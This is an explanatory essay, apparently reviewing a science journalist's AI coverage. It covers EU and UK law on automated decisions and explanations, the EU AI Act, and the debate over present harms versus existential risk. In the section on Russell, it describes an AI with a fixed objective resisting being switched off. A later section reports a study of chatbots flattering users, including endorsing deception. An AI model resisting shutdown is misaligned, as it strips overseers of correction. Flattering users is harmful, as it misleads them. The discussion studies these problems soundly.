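Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 do provide a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They argued that the information must be good enough for people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. This seems the better reading, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But lawmakers left the word "explanation" out of Article 22, so the sceptics had a serious case too. Mittelstadt told Sample at the time that the outcome would depend on how national and European courts interpreted the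 law.

### When a human signs off

Sample also warned that the safeguards would not apply if a person merely approved an automated decision, because it would no longer be "solely" automated. His concern is well founded. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, reported in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017) inquiry that a score can make it harder for people to reach a different decision. Her examples were doctors choosing cancer treatments and border guards looking at a traveller's risk score.

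The warning slightly overstates the law, though. In guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. But these guidelines don't bind courts, and an outsider would struggle to prove that an employee approved everything the computer suggested.

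The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with part of the problem in December 2023. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary published on a German legal blog, this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

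The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would struggle to get the score explained, since the agency would have no duty to explain it and the bank generally wouldn't know how. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

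This stops companies from avoiding the rules by having one calculate the score and another formally decide. The reasoning would fit Houston well, where SAS calculated the ratings and the school district ended contracts over them. However, the CJEU did not rule on a company whose own employee approves its system's recommendations, or say how closely the employee has to check them. That is the more obvious kind of rubber stamp, so Sample's warning still partly applies.

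### The right to an explanation

The dispute over explanations reached the CJEU because of a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. The agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, but refused to say more because of trade secrecy.

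In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. The company must give a concise, easily understood description of the procedure and principles it actually applied, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. A company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse it from the duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

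The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. The role of the authority or court is fairly close to that of the trusted third party that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi proposed in 2017, but it begins only after someone asks for an explanation and the company objects.

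The ruling makes Sample's claim too strong on this point. His sources' reading of the GDPR was respectable in 2017, but the CJEU has since sided with Selbst and Powles. The court relied partly on Recital 71 and partly on their practical argument that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand.

In practice the right is still hard to use. CK won in Austria's Federal Administrative Court in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had told her enough, although it had told her nothing new, and she had to sue again. The CJEU ruled more than five years after her first victory, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Her experience supports the warning in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) that individual rights of this kind place an unreasonable burden on ordinary people and can create a "transparency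 fallacy", the illusion of a remedy.

### The EU AI Act and its delays

The right that CK won applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a separate law from 2024, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system", so it can apply even if a person gives the decision real thought. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Someone who believes that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

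It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that make and use them. The EU said that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article depends on the high-risk category, and the rules defining that category are not yet in effect.

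An exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run. For high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, the Act will apply to the companies that make or use them only if the design changes significantly. A bank that keeps the same scoring software could apparently avoid Article 86 for years, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

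Several of the postponed rules relate to the proposals of 2017. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, similar to Winfield and Jirotka's recorder. Their designers will also have to make human oversight possible and warn overseers about the tendency to trust a machine too much. Makers will have to assess a system before selling it, which is something like Bryson's building inspection. However, in the sensitive fields that the Act lists, outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, while makers of other systems do their own assessments.

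### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain such decisions are now generally lawful, although strict conditions remain for those that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

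The Act is clearer than the GDPR about rubber-stamping. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so adding a person's signature isn't enough to change that. The Act doesn't define exactly what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can issue regulations on what counts.

The listed safeguards don't include an explanation. People in Britain can still request meaningful information about the logic of a decision, but British courts can choose whether to consider CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020. A British applicant in CK's position therefore can't be sure of the same result.

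### Is there a watchdog now?

Neither the EU nor Britain has a single body like the one Sample reported on in January 2017, though several regulators have some of its powers. Data protection authorities in each EU country are the closest match because they investigate individual complaints. Under the GDPR, they can demand all the information they need from a company, including information about its algorithms. But they deal only with personal data, and CK's case shows that a company can resist their orders for years.

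The AI Act adds national authorities to supervise AI systems, and countries were supposed to name them by August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a handful of EU members, including Ireland and Italy, had told the European Commission their authorities' main contact point in the summer of 2026. Mittelstadt's doubt about equipping a watchdog looks justified so far.

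The Commission's AI Office has gained stronger powers under the July 2026 regulation. It can order inspections, impose fines and charge companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. It supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally still supervise a specialist firm's credit-scoring or hiring software.

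In Britain the nearest equivalent is again the data protection regulator, which can inspect an organisation's systems and fine it. The Commons committee that heard Amoore's evidence found in 2018 that no single department oversaw the government's algorithms. Its report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, called for a public list of the important ones and a minister to supervise them. A government transparency standard now requires central departments to publish descriptions of such tools. This lets people find out that a system exists, which they often didn't know in 2017, but it gives nobody new powers to correct a bad decision.

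| Proposal in 2017 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An independent body to inspect algorithms (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi) | No single body; data protection authorities and the EU's AI Office have some of the powers |
| A binding right to an explanation (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi) | Recognised by the CJEU in 2025 for solely automated decisions; wider right in the AI Act, probably of little use before December 2027 |
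| No black boxes in core public agencies (AI Now) | No general ban in the EU or Britain |
| Licensing on the model of architecture (Bryson) | No general licence for developers; EU checks on high-risk systems from December 2027, mostly by their makers |
| A flight recorder for every robot (Winfield and Jirotka) | Built and under test by 2022; no general duty to fit one, but EU rules on automatic records for high-risk AI are on the way |

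## How did he weigh present harms against long-term risk?

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Long-term risk is the danger that much more capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. Its extreme form is existential risk, in which humanity dies out or never recovers.

Sample's 2017 articles are mostly about present harms. "Computer says no" doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control. In his January 2017 article on a watchdog, he quoted Alan Winfield, the roboticist behind the ethical black box: "This is not a future problem, it's here and now." Sample himself doesn't rank the two kinds of danger, and he has since covered both.

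### A backlash like the one against GM food

Four days before "Computer says no", Sample opened a Guardian series on AI with "Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn" (1 November 2017). The comparison came from two universities' evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Imperial College London warned that if regulation was too weak and serious accidents followed, the public might turn against AI as it had against genetically modified (GM) food. University College London expected the same if several uses of AI "developed badly". The worry is that people won't judge the technology case by case, so society could lose good products because of a few bad ones.

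The comparison is imperfect, because British supermarkets dropped GM food in the late 1990s without any proven case of it making a customer ill. Preventing accidents may not be enough to prevent a backlash. But the comparison still gives AI enthusiasts a reason to want regulation.

In his own summary, Sample wrote that nobody had set standards for testing AIs or required them to give reasons for their decisions, and that no organisation could investigate accidents. He listed biased systems, poorly tested products, the manipulation of voters, job losses and the concentration of wealth in a few firms. His example of poor testing was a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck. He noted that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was among the most vocal advocates of AI safety.

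His sources agreed that AI needed oversight but disagreed about its form. Kate Crawford, co-director of the AI Now Institute, wanted strong independent watchdogs to hold the major firms to account. Mark Walport, who oversaw most public funding of British science, was wary of regulation that might hamper research and preferred to monitor AI tools continuously once they were in use. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton University who had just co-chaired a review of the British AI industry, said a more diverse workforce should design software because everyone would use it.

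Maja Pantic, a computer scientist at Imperial, was more concerned about AI that works well. She said that job disruption could cause civil unrest, and that four companies were hiring so much academic talent that they could end up controlling 90% of innovation. Sample also cited a Bank of England warning that machines could take over 15 million British jobs by 2035. These dangers were still in the future in 2017, but they don't involve AI escaping human control, so they fit neither category in the usual division between present harms and long-term risk.

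### Russell's case for starting early

Sample devoted an episode of Science Weekly to long-term risk in October 2019, when he interviewed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the leading AI textbook. The episode, the Guardian's *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking* (2019), was about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which the programme summary describes as a warning of a future "in which humans are outsmarted by machines". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) considered the book important partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing about.

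Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and build it to achieve that as well as possible. Russell argues that this is dangerous even if machines never become conscious or malicious, because nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a very capable machine may sacrifice whatever the engineers left out. A machine whose only objective was to cure cancer quickly might give people tumours to run more trials. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it couldn't cure cancer once it was off.

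He proposes building machines that aim to do what people want but remain uncertain about what that is. Suppose such a machine has a plan whose value to its owner is *U*, which is negative if the owner would dislike the result. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is *E*[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner stop it, only the good plans go ahead, and

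$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

For example, if *U* is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, acting at once is worth 10 on average. An owner who has the final say blocks the plan 40% of the time. The plan is worth 30 on average the other 60% of the time, so asking first is worth 60% of 30, or 18. A machine with this design therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain of what its owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner often misjudges their own interests. Keeping a machine uncertain to the right degree is probably the hard part.

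Sceptics thought these concerns were premature. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that people were already planning the move to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

### Chatbots that flatter

In October 2025 Sample reported on chatbots that flatter their users, a different kind of harm from a refused loan or a lost job ("'Sycophantic' AI chatbots tell users what they want to hear, study shows"). Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues asked 11 chatbots for advice on personal matters and compared their answers with people's. The chatbots endorsed the user's behaviour about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

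The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The study, published in Science in March 2026, measured what people intended right after using a chatbot, so it does not show whether their relationships suffered.

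The legal remedies for automated decisions help little here, because people don't contest answers they like. The study also shows a small version of Russell's problem. A chatbot trained to earn good ratings will learn to please users, but its objective leaves out other things, including their relationships with other people. The same flaw can therefore cause harm now and, in a far more capable system, possibly a catastrophe.

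### The airship and the spreadsheet

In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, gave Sample a warning that doesn't fit neatly under either present harms or long-term risk ("Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster 'a real risk', says leading expert"). The Hindenburg was a German airship that caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people and ending public interest in airships. Wooldridge thought a disaster could do the same to AI, because commercial pressure was pushing companies to release products before they understood the flaws. He imagined a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered attack that grounds the world's airlines, or an AI mistake that brings down a major company.

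Such an accident hasn't happened yet, so it isn't a present harm. But it wouldn't require superintelligence either, only a widely used system and inadequate testing. Much as in the 2017 GM article, the concern is that one conspicuous failure could discredit the whole technology. The airship is a better comparison than GM because an airship disaster did happen.

Wooldridge also called AIs "glorified spreadsheets". He was objecting to companies that present chatbots as human-like, and he wanted people to see them as tools. As a description of what AI can do, the phrase was already doubtful in February and soon looked badly wrong. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In early September, OpenAI announced that it had solved a major mathematics problem that had been open for nearly a century.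 A spreadsheet carries out the calculation its user has set up, but this AI found a solution that no mathematician had. Its mathematical ability doesn't settle whether people should treat a chatbot as a person. Mythos also makes Wooldridge's main warning more credible, because an AI-powered attack was one of his scenarios.

Sample covered both events on Science Weekly. On 21 April he presented *Mythos* (Guardian, 2026), the episode on Anthropic's model, with Aisha Down, who reports on AI for the Guardian. They discussed some experts' doubts about the model's abilities, what the decision revealed about Anthropic's strategy, and whether the model might lead to more regulation. On 17 September he interviewed the mathematician Colva Roney-Dougal about the OpenAI result, after 25 Fields medallists had signed an open letter about AI companies' relationship with mathematics.

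His other AI episodes that autumn were closer to the subjects he covered in 2017. In a live recording on 3 September, he and the Guardian journalist Michael Safi discussed how chatbots are reshaping people's minds. On 15 October the paper's UK technology editor, Robert Booth, told him how employers use AI to record what their workers do minute by minute, according to the Guardian's episode notes.

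### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Mittelstadt and Wachter, two of Sample's main sources from 2017, give priority to present harms. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, they argued in *No need to wait for the future* that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers", such as bias, misinformation and the environmental harm caused by computing.

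Part of their case was that AI was not on a path to machines that surpass people, and that such machines might not be possible. That now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. They could still be right that talk about future risk draws attention away from present harms, because even a real danger can draw effort away from others. They showed that present harms exist, but gave no evidence that people were neglecting them because of this talk.

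Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends paying early attention to long-term risk. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His rough standard is commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths. A critic would therefore need to be extraordinarily sure that the danger isn't real before dismissing it, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for that.

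This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but it doesn't establish how much money or time the risk should get. Many imaginable catastrophes would meet such a low standard, so we still need evidence that this one is plausible and that work on it would help. Price relies on the concern of leading scientists such as Russell, though he accepts that there are major figures on both sides. He doesn't want to neglect present harms either, and he calls the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

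Another objection is that talk of doom benefits the AI industry by making its products sound powerful and attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone was doing less about present harms. The industry's claims could still be true, though its motives are a good reason to check them.

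In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) reject the division between present harms and long-term risk. They argue that policies, research directions and collaborations begun for today's problems could strongly affect what happens later, and that people working on those problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

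The cases in Sample's reporting also support a connection between present harms and long-term risk, since weaknesses such as systems that nobody can inspect, poor testing and commercial haste contribute to both. If outsiders can't tell why a model refused a loan, they will also struggle to tell whether a more capable model is pursuing the wrong objective. The overlap is only partial, though. Comparing false positive rates between groups can uncover discrimination but won't stop a machine from resisting shutdown.

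*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. On this view, work on present harms is also a way to reduce long-term risk. The paper proposes mechanisms by which these harms could worsen other risks but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

### Testing the distraction claim

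In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing style.

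Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe made existential risks seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how they affected the ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, researchers look for a value below 0.05.

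| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim predicts, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

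This is fairly good evidence that people can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, because a participant can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction, contrasting the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. Mittelstadt and Wachter may therefore be right about institutions even if they are wrong about the public.

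### How typical were his subjects?

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Most articles were prompted by industry activity, such as a company's product or announcement, and more of the sources came from industry than from any other group. Left-leaning outlets gave more emphasis to ethics and discrimination, and right-leaning ones to economics and geopolitics.

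By that standard, Sample's interest in bias was typical of a left-leaning paper like the Guardian but not of British AI news in general. His choice of sources was more unusual, since all seven people he quoted by name in the GM article were academics or public officials and none spoke for an AI company. His subjects also differed from those of alarmist coverage, which Hoes and Gilardi note often resembles warnings of existential risk.

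### How long is "long-term"?

When Sample interviewed Russell, superintelligence seemed a generation away. Dihal's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020) recounts that Russell loosely estimated it would arrive within his children's lifetime. By September 2026, some warnings were far more urgent. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could lead to human extinction by 2030 and said AI leaders shared the fear.

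Others reject such warnings altogether. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. But if Coxon's date is even roughly right, the catastrophe would come before 2035, the year by which the job losses in the GM article were expected. It could also come before August 2030, when some of the systems that public authorities already use have to comply with the EU AI Act. It was once easy to justify dealing with present harms first because the catastrophe seemed far off. Anyone who still wants that order now has to argue that the catastrophe is unlikely or that early work won't help prevent it.
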